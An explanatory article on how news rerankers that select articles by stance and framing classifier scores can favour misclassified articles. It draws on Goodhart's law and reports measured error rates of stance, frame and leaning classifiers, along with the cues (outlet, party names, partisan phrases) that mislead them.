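# How News Rerankers That Optimize Stance and Framing Scores Select Misclassified Articles

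## How a news reranker uses stance and framing labels

A news recommender is software that chooses which articles a website or app shows each reader. Most recommenders rank articles by predicted interest, learned from the reader's past clicks. Some add a step that mixes in opposing viewpoints, which depends on a classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a label such as "against the new law". Ranking articles by a classifier's output affects how often misclassified articles are selected, and under some conditions they are selected far more often than in a random draw from the same articles. Direct measurements from live news sites are scarce, so the evidence comes largely from experiments with related systems and from statistical theory.

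The motivation for reranking news by stance and framing comes from ideas about the role of the press. In *Are we human, or are we users?*, Reuver, Mattis and colleagues (2021) note that nearly every strand of democratic theory holds that citizens should encounter opinions they do not share. Recommenders that diversify only by topic do not achieve this. A reader who gets one article on the coronavirus and another on a farmers' strike may see only one opinion on each. This problem led Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) to build a reranker around framing in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*. Reuver and colleagues also warn that readers differ in how much disagreement they accept, and that too much can harden their views.

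### One article's path to the reader

In January 2024 South Korea's National Assembly passed a law to end the dog-meat trade. For *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected human stance labels for 2,000 Korean news articles on 47 issues, including this ban. One of the articles opens with the worries of people in the trade and ends with a vendor who pays 1.6 million won a month in rent, can no longer get meat, and doubts that the shop can stay open. The annotators labelled it opposed to the ban. Suppose a reader has just finished another article, in which animal rights groups celebrate the vote.

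The recommender first retrieves candidates by comparing the article just read, or the reader's whole history, with everything available and keeping the closest matches. Lee and colleagues tested a simulated recommender that kept 20 articles at this step. The retrieved articles form the candidate pool, and each has a relevance score that estimates how well it fits the reader. The vendor's story may well get in, since it shares a subject and much of its vocabulary with the celebratory piece. If it does not, no later step can add it, because a reranker only reorders or filters what retrieval has found. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, give this limit as their reason for building diversity into the recommender model itself.

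The classifier then gives each candidate a viewpoint score, a number or label representing the viewpoint the article expresses. The reranker combines viewpoint scores with relevance scores to produce a short list. On Blendle, the Dutch news platform where Mulder and colleagues ran their reranker, the list had three places below the article, so one mislabeled article takes up a third of the list. The measure that matters to readers is precision at the top, the share of displayed articles whose label is correct, which can be well below the classifier's accuracy over the whole pool. For a reader who wants the other side, the harmful error is the false positive, an article labeled as expressing an opposing viewpoint when it doesn't.

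### Stance, frame and political leaning

A text's stance is its position on a named issue, which can be for, against or neutral. Lee and colleagues use these three classes, and their neutral examples include an article on the ban that presents both the jubilant campaigners and the angry trade association. Stance can also have degrees. *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions* (Draws, Inel and colleagues, 2022) uses a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting), so a mild objection and a furious one get different scores.

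A frame consists of the aspects of an issue that an article makes prominent. Mulder and colleagues follow the communication scholar Robert Entman, who says a frame can include a problem, its causes, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Few texts include all four. In Mulder and colleagues' example, the problem is an approaching second coronavirus wave, the cause is government policy, the judgement is that the response came too late, and the remedy is measures that take effect at a fixed level of infection.

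Political leaning is the position of a text or its author on a spectrum such as left to right. It describes a whole outlook and doesn't have to concern a particular issue. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) review the concepts that language researchers use for viewpoints. They treat ideology as stable across topics, while a stance always has a target and can vary between targets.

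Stance, frame and political leaning are separate properties of the vendor's story. Its stance is against the ban, and its frame is economic because it covers rent, takings and suppliers. In another article from the same set, the dog-meat trade association also opposes the ban, but in a legal frame. It complains that the law removes the freedom to choose one's occupation, and it plans a constitutional appeal. Nothing in the vendor's troubles places the story on the left or the right. Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they wanted to measure political diversity. They had to assign each stance to a progressive, moderate or conservative camp by hand, because the match between stance and camp varies by issue. The newspaper's name does not determine the story's leaning either, since, as Daffara and colleagues observe, information about a source may not match the perspective in the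 text.

### Probabilities, thresholds and the decision boundary

Most stance classifiers compute a probability for each class, and a rule turns the probabilities into a label. In an invented example, the vendor's story gets 0.58 for "against", 0.34 for "neutral" and 0.08 for "for". The usual rule picks the class with the highest probability, so the label is "against". A system that only needs to know whether an article opposes the ban can instead label it as opposing if the probability of "against" is at least 0.5.

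The decision boundary is the probability at which the label switches, here 0.5. Articles at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, and an article at 0.49 gets a different one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the label from the vendor's story, even though its text is the same.

The probability is an estimate. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the articles it scores at 0.8 deserve the label, but nothing guarantees this. It may give a wrong label a probability of 0.97, which is a confident error. News articles are prone to such errors because their position is seldom expressed in one place. In the example that Lee and colleagues' annotators marked as supporting the ban, the headline and lead report the campaigners' delight, but the lead also reports the trade association's protest, and the last paragraph neutrally describes a threat to release two million dogs in Seoul.

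### Two ways to use the output

Label rules work with the label alone. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, apply a simple one to chatbots that answer from retrieved documents: the chatbot gets two documents for, two against and one neutral. A news recommender can likewise aim at a target distribution of labels. Li and colleagues write this as a problem in which every article *i* has a variable *x*ᵢ, equal to 1 if the system shows the article and 0 if it does not. A list of ten articles with four opposing ones would then be the solution to

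maximize Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to Σ *x*ᵢ = 10 and Σ *o*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = 4,

where *c*ᵢ is the relevance score and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the label is "opposing". The constraints contain no probabilities. Every article on the right side of the boundary counts in full, and relevance alone decides which of them fill the four places.

Score maximization keeps the number. The reranker adds a continuous viewpoint score to the relevance score and sorts:

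rank = (1 − *w*) · relevance + *w* · viewpoint score

The weight *w* runs from 0, where only relevance counts, to 1, where only viewpoint does. In an invented example where the viewpoint score is the probability of "against", article A has relevance 0.9 and viewpoint score 0.55, and article B has 0.4 and 0.99. At *w* = 0.2, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.52. At *w* = 0.6, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.75. The two scores are equal at about *w* = 0.53. A rule that reserves one place for the most relevant article labeled "against", with a threshold of 0.5, would always choose A, because both articles get the label and A is more relevant. So the reranker can show readers very different articles from the same classifier output, depending on its objective.

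A viewpoint score can also be a position on a scale instead of a probability. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score YouTube videos from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They used the scores to assess rankings, but a reranker could also sort videos by how far their scores are from the average score of the videos the viewer has watched.

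In both objectives so far, an article's value does not depend on which other articles are similar to it. Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR) adds that dependence. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it to reduce repetition in search results and summaries. The system fills the list one place at a time, and each time it takes the candidate *d* with the highest value of

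λ · Sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(*d*, *s*)

Here *q* is the query or, in a news recommender, the article just read, and Sim measures similarity. The maximum is taken over the articles *s* already on the list, so a candidate is penalized for its similarity to the closest match among them. At λ = 1 the formula ranks candidates only by relevance, and at λ = 0 it ranks them only by how much they differ from that closest match.

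MMR diversifies articles by whichever feature Sim compares. If Sim compares content, the mix of stances can stay unbalanced because, as Yang and colleagues point out, documents on the same side may use different arguments and wording. Mulder and colleagues therefore use a distance between frames in the formula, and Lee and colleagues use predicted stance labels.

With stance or framing labels, MMR behaves much like a label rule. Suppose that two articles have similarity 1 if their labels match and 0 if they do not. After the first pick, a candidate with a new label avoids the penalty of 1 − λ. It takes the next place unless its relevance is more than (1 − λ)/λ below that of the best same-label candidate, a margin of 0.25 at λ = 0.8. Once the list holds one article of each label, all remaining candidates receive the same penalty and relevance decides the rest. MMR on bare labels therefore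 tends to include each stance early, but unlike a quota it does not balance a long list. With a continuous distance between frames, MMR behaves more like score maximization, and at a low λ it favors whichever candidate the measure places furthest from the articles already selected.

Some newer rerankers have no explicit formula. Ghasemian and colleagues gave language models summaries of a user's last ten videos and of 30 candidates, and instructed them to widen the range of topics and ideologies, keep the list relevant, and demote conspiratorial or extreme material. The instruction sets no quota and no *w*, so the only way to see how the models balance these goals is to examine the lists they produce.

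### Goodhart's law

Every reranker optimizes a proxy for what its designers want. Economists were the first to encounter the problem this creates. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how central banks in the early 1970s chose monetary indicators that had a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, after which the relationship mostly broke down. Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

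Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in a 2017 online post. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, developed these with simple mathematical models but ran no experiments. The paper distinguishes a goal *G* from a proxy *M* that someone selects on. In a news reranker, *M* is the viewpoint score and *G* is the viewpoint the article expresses. In the causal form of the law, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. This form matters little for choosing among articles that already exist.

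Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the score. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score *M* as the true value *G* plus normally distributed noise. A very high score probably reflects both a high *G* and luck, so selecting high scores also selects for luck. This effect grows with selection pressure, meaning how strongly the ranking selects on the score. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of a high score's excess over the mean is noise. The 10 highest-scoring of 100 articles then have scores that overstate their true value by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise, and the 10 highest-scoring of 10,000 by about 2.4. Their true value rises by the same amount, so under these assumptions harder selection still finds better articles, but their scores overstate their value by more. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded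 Agency*, compare this to drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the team will still disappoint anyone who expected the general trend to hold for the players picked.

In extremal Goodhart, a proxy can track the goal well over the ordinary range but fail at the extremes, because people learned the relationship from ordinary cases or because other forces operate at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge in a storm beyond its design limits, where it reads too low and its readings no longer indicate damage as they used to. Mild selection may give no warning of this failure, since it hardly ever reaches such cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines how bad the outcome gets. When very large errors are not rare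 enough, pushing the measure up can make the goal worse, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimization is merely useless.

In adversarial Goodhart, something optimizes against the measure. In the textbook example, which may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A publisher would be doing much the same by rewording an article until the classifier returns the label that earns it a place on the list. The pressure can also come from inside the system, with no human opponent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and varied enough space is bound to find options that exploit the measure, and that these appear only once the search is powerful. A ranking policy that learns from the classifier's scores is a search of this kind.

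## How often stance and framing classifiers are wrong about news

Goodhart's law applies only when a score differs from what it is meant to measure, and the scores of news classifiers often do. The best published systems assign the wrong stance to between a quarter and two fifths of the full articles in their test sets. These error rates all come from hand-labelled research collections, and none comes from a live news site.

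### The K-News-Stance test

The Korean articles on the dog-meat ban come from K-News-Stance, a dataset Lee and colleagues published in 2025. It contains analysis and opinion pieces that 31 outlets published between June 2022 and June 2024. It leaves out straight news reports, which take positions less often. The labels are almost evenly split, with 638 supportive articles, 674 neutral and 688 oppositional. The systems could learn from articles on 24 issues and were tested on 1,001 articles about the other 23. A news site also has to classify articles on an issue its system hasn't seen when a new controversy starts.

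A classifier that always answered "oppositional" would be right for 35 per cent of the test articles. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled articles, was right for 59.4 per cent. Gemini-2.0-flash, a general-purpose model, was right for 66.1 per cent when instructed to reason step by step. In the best realistic system, RoBERTa labelled the stance of each article's headline, opening paragraph, conclusion and direct quotations, and Gemini then classified the article with those labels inserted, guided by six worked examples. This system was right for 67.8 per cent of the articles, so it was wrong for nearly one in three.

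Lee and colleagues tested how much errors in the segment labels hurt the system by replacing RoBERTa's predictions with the annotators' own labels. Gemini's accuracy in the same set-up rose to 77.7 per cent, and a small fine-tuned model, EXAONE-2.4b, reached 83.7 per cent. These figures are an upper bound, because no live system has perfect segment labels. EXAONE still misclassified about one article in six. Many of the errors involved articles that quote several people with conflicting views, where the model had the stance of every quotation but misjudged the stance of the article.

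The best realistic system was right for 78 per cent of opinion pieces and 66.7 per cent of analysis pieces, which fits with opinion writers stating their positions more openly. The test set had only 100 opinion pieces, compared with 901 analysis pieces, so the 78 per cent figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way and the size of the gap is uncertain.

Supportive articles were the hardest to classify. Without segment labels, Gemini classified 128 of the 323 supportive articles as neutral and 48 as oppositional, so fewer than half were correct. Adding segment labels reduced these errors, but supportive articles remained the hardest class. One of them listed the benefits of a politician's plan to cut the National Assembly to 250 seats. A human would read this as an argument for the plan, but the segment classifier missed it.

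### Newer models on the same articles

Part of the same team later tested newer models in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation* (Lee, Han and Park, 2026), using the 1,816 K-News-Stance articles that had a press photograph, 907 of them for testing. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 60.4 per cent on those 907, one point more than in the 2025 test, so the smaller set seems about as hard.

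Their method turns an article's hints into a picture. One model writes a specification for an image that would convey the article's framing, including who appears in it, the angle and the lighting. An image generator draws it, and another model then classifies the article using both the text and the picture. The table gives the results with and without the picture. The class columns show F1, which combines precision (the share of articles given a label that were labeled correctly) and recall (the share of articles belonging to a class that were given its label). A perfect F1 is 1.

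| Model | Input | Accuracy | F1 supportive | F1 neutral | F1 oppositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | text | 71.2% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-3-flash | text and generated image | 74.6% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Claude-4.6-sonnet | text | 63.6% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Claude-4.6-sonnet | text and generated image | 69.4% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | text | 65.3% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
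| GPT-5.4-mini | text and generated image | 67.1% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The best error rate has fallen from about 32 to 25 per cent, and neutral articles are now the weakest class for all three models. The pictures contribute to this weakness. Lee, Han and Park examined 55 articles that Gemini-3-flash classified correctly from the text alone but incorrectly when also given the picture. Annotators had labelled 51 of them neutral, and most of the errors shifted towards supportive. One article reported neutrally on a plan to bring back conscripted police, but the generated image showed officers patrolling a bright street, and the model's label changed to supportive. Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.4-mini are lighter models in their makers' ranges, so larger ones may do better.

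### German articles

Accuracy is lower on CheeSE, a collection of German-language articles from Swiss news outlets. Each article comes with a debate question, such as whether abortion is morally acceptable. Both Korean teams removed unclear and unrelated articles, then used 762 of the remaining 1,762 for testing. The best 2025 system reached 61.4 per cent, 6.4 points below its Korean result. The best 2026 system reached 61.8 per cent, almost 13 points below its Korean result. A program that always answered "discussing", CheeSE's equivalent of neutral, would score 44 per cent.

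The classes in CheeSE are uneven, with only 124 of the 762 test articles against the proposition. Macro-F1, the average of the three classes' F1 scores, rose from 0.58 to 0.62 between the two studies while accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the newer system mainly improved on a smaller class. The 2025 system's segment classifier was also at a disadvantage because CheeSE has no labels for headlines or quotations, so it had to train on segments labeled with the stance of the whole article.

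Alam, Iana and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems*, avoided CheeSE because its classes were uneven. They trained a classifier on a larger and better balanced German collection and used it to label 4,557 articles about refugees and migration. The classifier had only two labels, "in favour" and "against", so it had to give one of them to every neutral article. They left human checks of these labels to future work, and the classifier's error rate on the 4,557 articles is therefore unknown.

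### Why articles are harder than posts

Most research on stance detection uses short texts such as tweets, whose authors often state a position outright. Journalists who write analysis tend not to, because professional norms favour detached reporting. Their positions, if they have any, show in their choice of sources, emphasis and wording.

Cues to an article's stance are spread unevenly through its text. In K-News-Stance, about half of the headlines and opening paragraphs are neutral, but only a third of whole articles are. Supportive articles are especially likely to lack an early cue. Supportive headlines make up 21 per cent of the total and oppositional ones 29 per cent, although the two classes are nearly the same size at article level. This may partly explain why models so often label supportive articles neutral.

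Quotations can also mislead a classifier. Articles in the collection have an average of 7.6 quotations, often from both sides of the dispute, and one has 39. Lee and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how closely the stance of each part of an article matches the stance of the whole. Headlines, opening paragraphs and conclusions scored about 0.7, and quotations about 0.3. A classifier that weighs quotations the same as the rest of the text would give a critic's single sentence as much influence as the writer's conclusion.

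Long articles are also harder to classify because language models lose details in them. The average K-News-Stance article has 1,483 characters and the longest 8,185. But the best model that Lee and colleagues tried on single segments classified only 67.1 per cent of them correctly, about the same as the best system on whole articles. A lone headline or quotation gives little context, while a whole article gives more evidence, including more that conflicts. Neither Korean study ran the same system on posts and articles, so the difference in accuracy between the two remains unmeasured.

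People also struggle to judge stance from partial texts. Lee, Han and Park showed 200 Korean readers the headline and first two or three sentences of nine articles and asked them to identify each article's stance. Without a picture, the readers were right about 31 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing among three answers. Adding generated pictures raised this to 37.8 per cent. Nine articles are a small sample, but the result fits the high share of neutral openings. Readers who skim a recommendation list may therefore be unable to notice a wrong label.

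### New topics

News classifiers have to handle issues that were absent from their training data, and their results on new topics vary a great deal. Reuver's *Democratically healthy news recommendation* describes a rerun of a 2019 experiment with 25,492 arguments about eight disputes, including the death penalty, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The rerun trained each model on seven topics and tested it on the eighth. The smaller version of the language model BERT averaged an F1 of 0.62, close to the original result. The larger version averaged 0.60 and did badly in half of its ten training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. Performance also varied by topic, which was not visible in the original study's single average.

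Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, tested stance classifiers on seven collections of debate, forum and Twitter texts, with only 100 training examples from each. Macro-F1 averaged 0.447 over all the models and collections. One version of the task was to classify whether two texts were on the same side, which is close to what a viewpoint-diverse recommender has to do. On the four collections whose test topics were all absent from the training data, one type of model scored 0.77, 0.73, 0.56 and 0.46 on this version, where guessing would give about 0.5. The two best scores came from formal proposals on debate websites, and the 0.56 came from a mixture of web pages about one-word topics such as "abortion". Training on more topics did not reliably improve the scores.

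The low average is weak evidence about current models, which are larger, and about news, because the texts were not news articles. The spread matters more for a recommender, because a system that works well on this month's issues may fail on next month's. The 67.8 per cent from K-News-Stance is itself an average over 23 issues.

### Frames and political leaning

Frame classifiers have a similar record. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested them on American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two researchers drew up a codebook of seven frames, such as failures of public health or the experiences of affected people, and marked which of these appeared in each of 100 articles. An article could have several frames or none. The study scored each model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when two sets of labels match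 completely.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average kappa of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.72. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached 0.52 and 0.46 without extra training. Results differed sharply between frames. Claude scored 0.95 on the frame about racial disparities and the stigma of the name "monkeypox", but 0.42 on the frame about how strongly the authorities should respond. Some frames appeared in only nine or ten test articles, so scores for single frames are rough.

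Plain accuracy would make these systems look much better, because the average frame appeared in only 20 per cent of the articles. A program that never reported any frame would agree with the researchers on 80 per cent of decisions. Claude agreed on 87 per cent, and a simple classifier that only counts words agreed on 83 per cent, but the word counter's kappa was 0.28. The open-weight models also reported many frames that the articles did not contain. A reranker that looks for a frame the reader has not yet seen would treat each of those false positives as a good candidate.

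Classifying political leaning is a separate task, with results in the same range. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared models' predictions with the left, center and right labels that experts at the American site AllSides had given to news articles. Without extra training, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B had macro-F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.55. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 0.72.

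### When careful readers disagree

All of these scores treat human labels as correct, but people also disagree about news. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two trained annotators labelled K-News-Stance, with alphas from 0.68 to 0.84 across whole articles and their parts. With three equally common labels, chance alone would produce disagreement on two thirds of the articles, so these alphas mean the annotators chose different labels on roughly 11 to 21 per cent. They then settled their differences by discussion. If each prevailed in half of the disputes, one annotator alone would have matched the final labels on about 89 to 95 per cent of the articles. By this rough calculation, the best 2026 system scores about 15 to 20 points below a single trained reader, still well short of the limit that human disagreement places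 on a meaningful score.

The limit is much lower for other labels, because annotators agree on them less. Draws and colleagues cite a stance collection on which annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.81 with two classes and 0.60 with three. They also cite a study in which two trained annotators looked for frames in 156 political news articles, with an alpha of 0.58 for the economic-consequences frame and 0.21 for the morality frame. A classifier trained on morality labels like these learns from examples that a second annotator would often have labeled differently.

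Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. In the mpox study, the two researchers had a kappa of 0.57 when they first worked separately and 0.84 after discussing their differences. Claude's 0.63 is close to their first attempt. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, and for each task the three of them and 13 language models labelled 100 texts using the same written instructions. Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and disagreed mostly on the texts that divided the humans. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among the humans and between humans and models.

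This seems to conflict with the gap of 15 to 20 points on Korean news, but the human baselines differ. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not take part. The K-News-Stance annotators were trained, had detailed guidelines and could read other articles on the same issue. The tasks also differ, since none of the 14 involved classifying the stance of a whole news article into three classes.

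Better instructions would not remove all disagreement. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) points out that people judge political stance and media bias through their own values and experiences, so they can differ without anyone making a mistake.

Errors on news fall into two groups. An article is plainly mislabelled if careful readers who follow the same codebook agree on its stance and the classifier gives another, such as labelling the dog-meat vendor's story supportive of the ban. An article is contested if such readers remain divided, perhaps because it quotes both sides at length but closes with one of them. A contested article is misclassified only relative to a stated codebook and group of readers, when its label differs from the one most of them chose. Recording how the readers split is more informative than recording only the majority's label. If six of ten readers see opposition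 to a law, a classifier that gives "against" a probability of 0.6 describes the article well, and one that gives 0.97 is overconfident, even though both match the majority's label. For a reader who supports the law, this article is a weak opposing viewpoint at best, since four in ten readers do not see it as one.

### Errors by class and the few articles shown

The effect of a classification error on a recommendation list depends on its direction. Suppose a reranker is meant to show readers the opposing view on a new law. In the 2025 test, Gemini without segment labels called 48 of 323 supportive articles oppositional, and a reader who supports the law could be shown any of these as the case against it. It called another 128 supportive articles neutral, which removes them from the candidates for a reader who opposes the law. Neutral articles misclassified as supportive because of the generated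 pictures would be false positives for that reader.

The share of "opposing" labels that are correct also depends on how many opposing articles are in the pool. Suppose a classifier is right for 80 per cent of opposing articles and 80 per cent of all others. In a pool of 100 articles with 50 opposing, it labels 50 as opposing, and 40 of those labels are correct. In a pool of 100 with only 10 opposing, it labels 26 as opposing, and 8 are correct. Its accuracy is 80 per cent in both pools, but the share of correct "opposing" labels falls from 80 to 31 per cent. K-News-Stance has equal classes and no straight news, so a live pool with many neutral reports would probably produce more false positives than scores on K-News-Stance suggest.

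Even accuracy measured on the right pool can differ greatly from precision among the top-ranked articles, because a reranker does not pick at random. If 25 of 100 candidates have wrong labels, a random list of three would contain 0.75 mislabelled articles on average. But if the errors are mainly in the articles with the highest scores, or in those most similar to what the reader already likes, all three could be mislabelled while accuracy over the pool stays at 75 per cent.

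## Which cues stand in for viewpoint

A classifier can label many articles correctly without detecting their viewpoint if it relies on a cue that usually accompanies the viewpoint, such as an outlet's writing style, a party's name or an angry tone. Articles that have the cue but not the viewpoint then tend to get the same wrong label, and a reranker can move them to the top together. Nearly all the experiments that exposed these cues were run outside any recommender, so the examples below of articles that a reranker would wrongly promote are illustrations.

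### The outlet

Outlets mostly publish articles that match their own political leaning, so a classifier can learn to recognize the outlet instead of judging the article. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each rated left, center or right by AllSides. Only 1,080, or 3.11 per cent, had a different rating from their outlet. A program that identified the outlet and returned its rating would therefore be right about 97 per cent of the time, without assessing what the article argued.

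The team deleted the names of authors and outlets from the texts and set aside 1,200 articles for testing, 100 from each of 12 outlets. They then trained the same models on two splits of the data, a random split that included other articles from the 12 test outlets in the training data and a split by outlet that included none. The table gives the results for BERT, with two methods the team used to discourage it from learning the source.

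| Training of BERT | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 79.8% |
| Split by outlet | 0.36 | 36.8% |
| Split by outlet, adversarial training | 0.44 | 46.2% |
| Split by outlet, triplet training | 0.48 | 51.4% |
| No model, always the most common label | 0.20 | 41.7% |

On unfamiliar outlets, BERT was right less often than a program that always gives the most common label. Deleting the names did not hide the source. When the team trained it to identify the outlet from the cleaned text, BERT picked the right one out of 73 for 80 per cent of articles.

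Adversarial training adds a second classifier, which is trained to identify the outlet from the main model's internal representation of the article. The main model learns to predict the leaning while making the second classifier fail. This recovered 8 of the 45 points of macro-F1 that BERT had lost. Triplet training uses sets of three articles on one topic. It pulls together the representations of two articles that share a leaning but come from different outlets, and pushes apart those of two that share an outlet but differ in leaning. This recovered 13 points. The team trained each model only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but a 45-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a single run.

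Designers still have a reason to keep the source as a cue, because it raises average accuracy. A classifier given only the Twitter biographies of an outlet's followers reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 on the same test, higher than any version of BERT given only the text of articles from unfamiliar outlets.

A competition on a related task also gave reason to distrust labels taken from publishers. In *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019), teams had to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning one-sided articles that ignore or fiercely attack opposing views. Three people had rated each of the 1,273 articles in one collection, while the 754,000 articles in the other inherited their publisher's label. The winner among 42 teams correctly classified 82.2 per cent of the individually rated test articles after training only on the smaller collection. It had tried the larger one but could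 not improve its results with it. Among the top teams, only the third-placed one used the larger collection, and only to pick out telling phrases.

Kiesel and colleagues suspect that the publisher labels are wrong for the most instructive articles, which are the mild ones from partisan publishers and the partisan ones from mainstream publishers. A system can learn the difference between partisanship and house style only from these articles. The teams also ranked very differently on the two test sets, one labeled by publisher and the other rated article by article. The overall winner came eighth on the publisher-labeled set, and the team that came first on that set came 27th on the other.

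A reranker with this cue would wrongly promote mild pieces from partisan outlets, and such pieces may be much more common than 3.11 per cent suggests. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (van den Berg and Markert, 2020) used 300 articles whose leaning a human annotator had judged one by one. Of the 100 from Fox News, 50 leaned right, 38 were centrist and 12 leaned left. Of the 100 from the Huffington Post, 38 leaned left, 52 were centrist and 10 leaned right. AllSides chooses articles to represent each side's coverage of an event, which may keep untypical ones out of the collection that Baly and colleagues used. Agreement between articles and publishers also varies with the material. In *The explanation makes sense*, labels for short news snippets matched the publisher's in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent in earlier work.

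A reranker might use a classifier that responds to Fox's style to find right-leaning articles for a left-leaning reader. Half of the articles it selected from a pool like those 100 Fox articles would not lean right.

### Named authors and parties

Large language models can classify texts without training on outlet labels, but their general training data links parties and countries with positions. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether naming a party changes the label a model gives the same statement. They gave two GPT and two Llama models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each in five versions. One version named no party, and each of the others added the name of the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

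When a statement carried the Greens' name, the language models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to label it positive about immigration. When it carried the FPÖ's name, they were 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. The names of the two centrist parties had smaller effects in the expected directions. In the original experiment with human coders, only the Greens' and the FPÖ's names made a difference, and the effect was smaller than in the language models. Under the same statistical model, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and by about 46 for the language models.

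It is reasonable to use the party's name to interpret a vague sentence, such as one about "modern and objective" policy. But the name can mislead when a statement departs from the party's usual line. If the FPÖ published a plea for more foreign nurses, its name would push the label towards "negative", and a reranker might offer the plea to a supporter of immigration as the opposing view.

An author's nationality can have a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, each under ten descriptions of its author. All four gave lower ratings when the author was "a person from China". The effect was strongest in the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, whose agreement on international politics fell by 24 points compared with statements that had no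 named author. It rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and at 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning included the point that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle.

These ratings measure agreement with a statement, not the stance a model assigns to it. Neither experiment attached an outlet's name to a news article, so the effect of a visible masthead on a stance label is unknown. Removing the masthead would not fully solve the problem, since BERT could identify most outlets without it.

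### Partisan phrases

Some expressions reveal a writer's political side on almost any subject. In American news, "extreme right" appears mostly in liberal articles, whether they are about guns or immigration. A model that learns this association on one subject will apply it to others. *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation* (Shivaram, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a reader's politics differ between subjects, such as when they prefer liberal articles on gun control and conservative ones on immigration.

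The researchers sampled 100,000 articles from a collection of 900,000 from 41 sources, grouped them by subject with a clustering program, and formed 45 pairs of topics from the groups. For each pair, they simulated a reader with opposite preferences on the two topics and trained a recommender on that reader's likes and dislikes. Nine tenths of the training articles came from the first topic and one tenth from the second, as when a new issue enters the news. The test articles were split evenly between the two topics.

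On the second topic, the standard model predicted the reader's preferences correctly for 49.8 per cent of the articles, no better than chance. A comparison model that was given the topics and learned each one separately reached 59.6 per cent from the same few examples. The standard model lost those almost 10 points of accuracy because of what it had learned from the first topic.

The team then listed the 200 words that best predicted political leaning across all subjects, among them "socialist", "rightwing", "Giuliani" and "Ocasio-Cortez". They added a penalty that grew the more the model's summary of an article resembled these words. Accuracy on the second topic rose to 52.5 per cent, but accuracy on the first fell from 68.2 to 66.4. A different method also trained the model to predict a missing word of the headline, which drew its attention to words specific to the article. This reached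 53.1 per cent on the second topic. Using both methods gave 55.2 per cent, a little over half of the possible gain, without a significant loss on the first topic.

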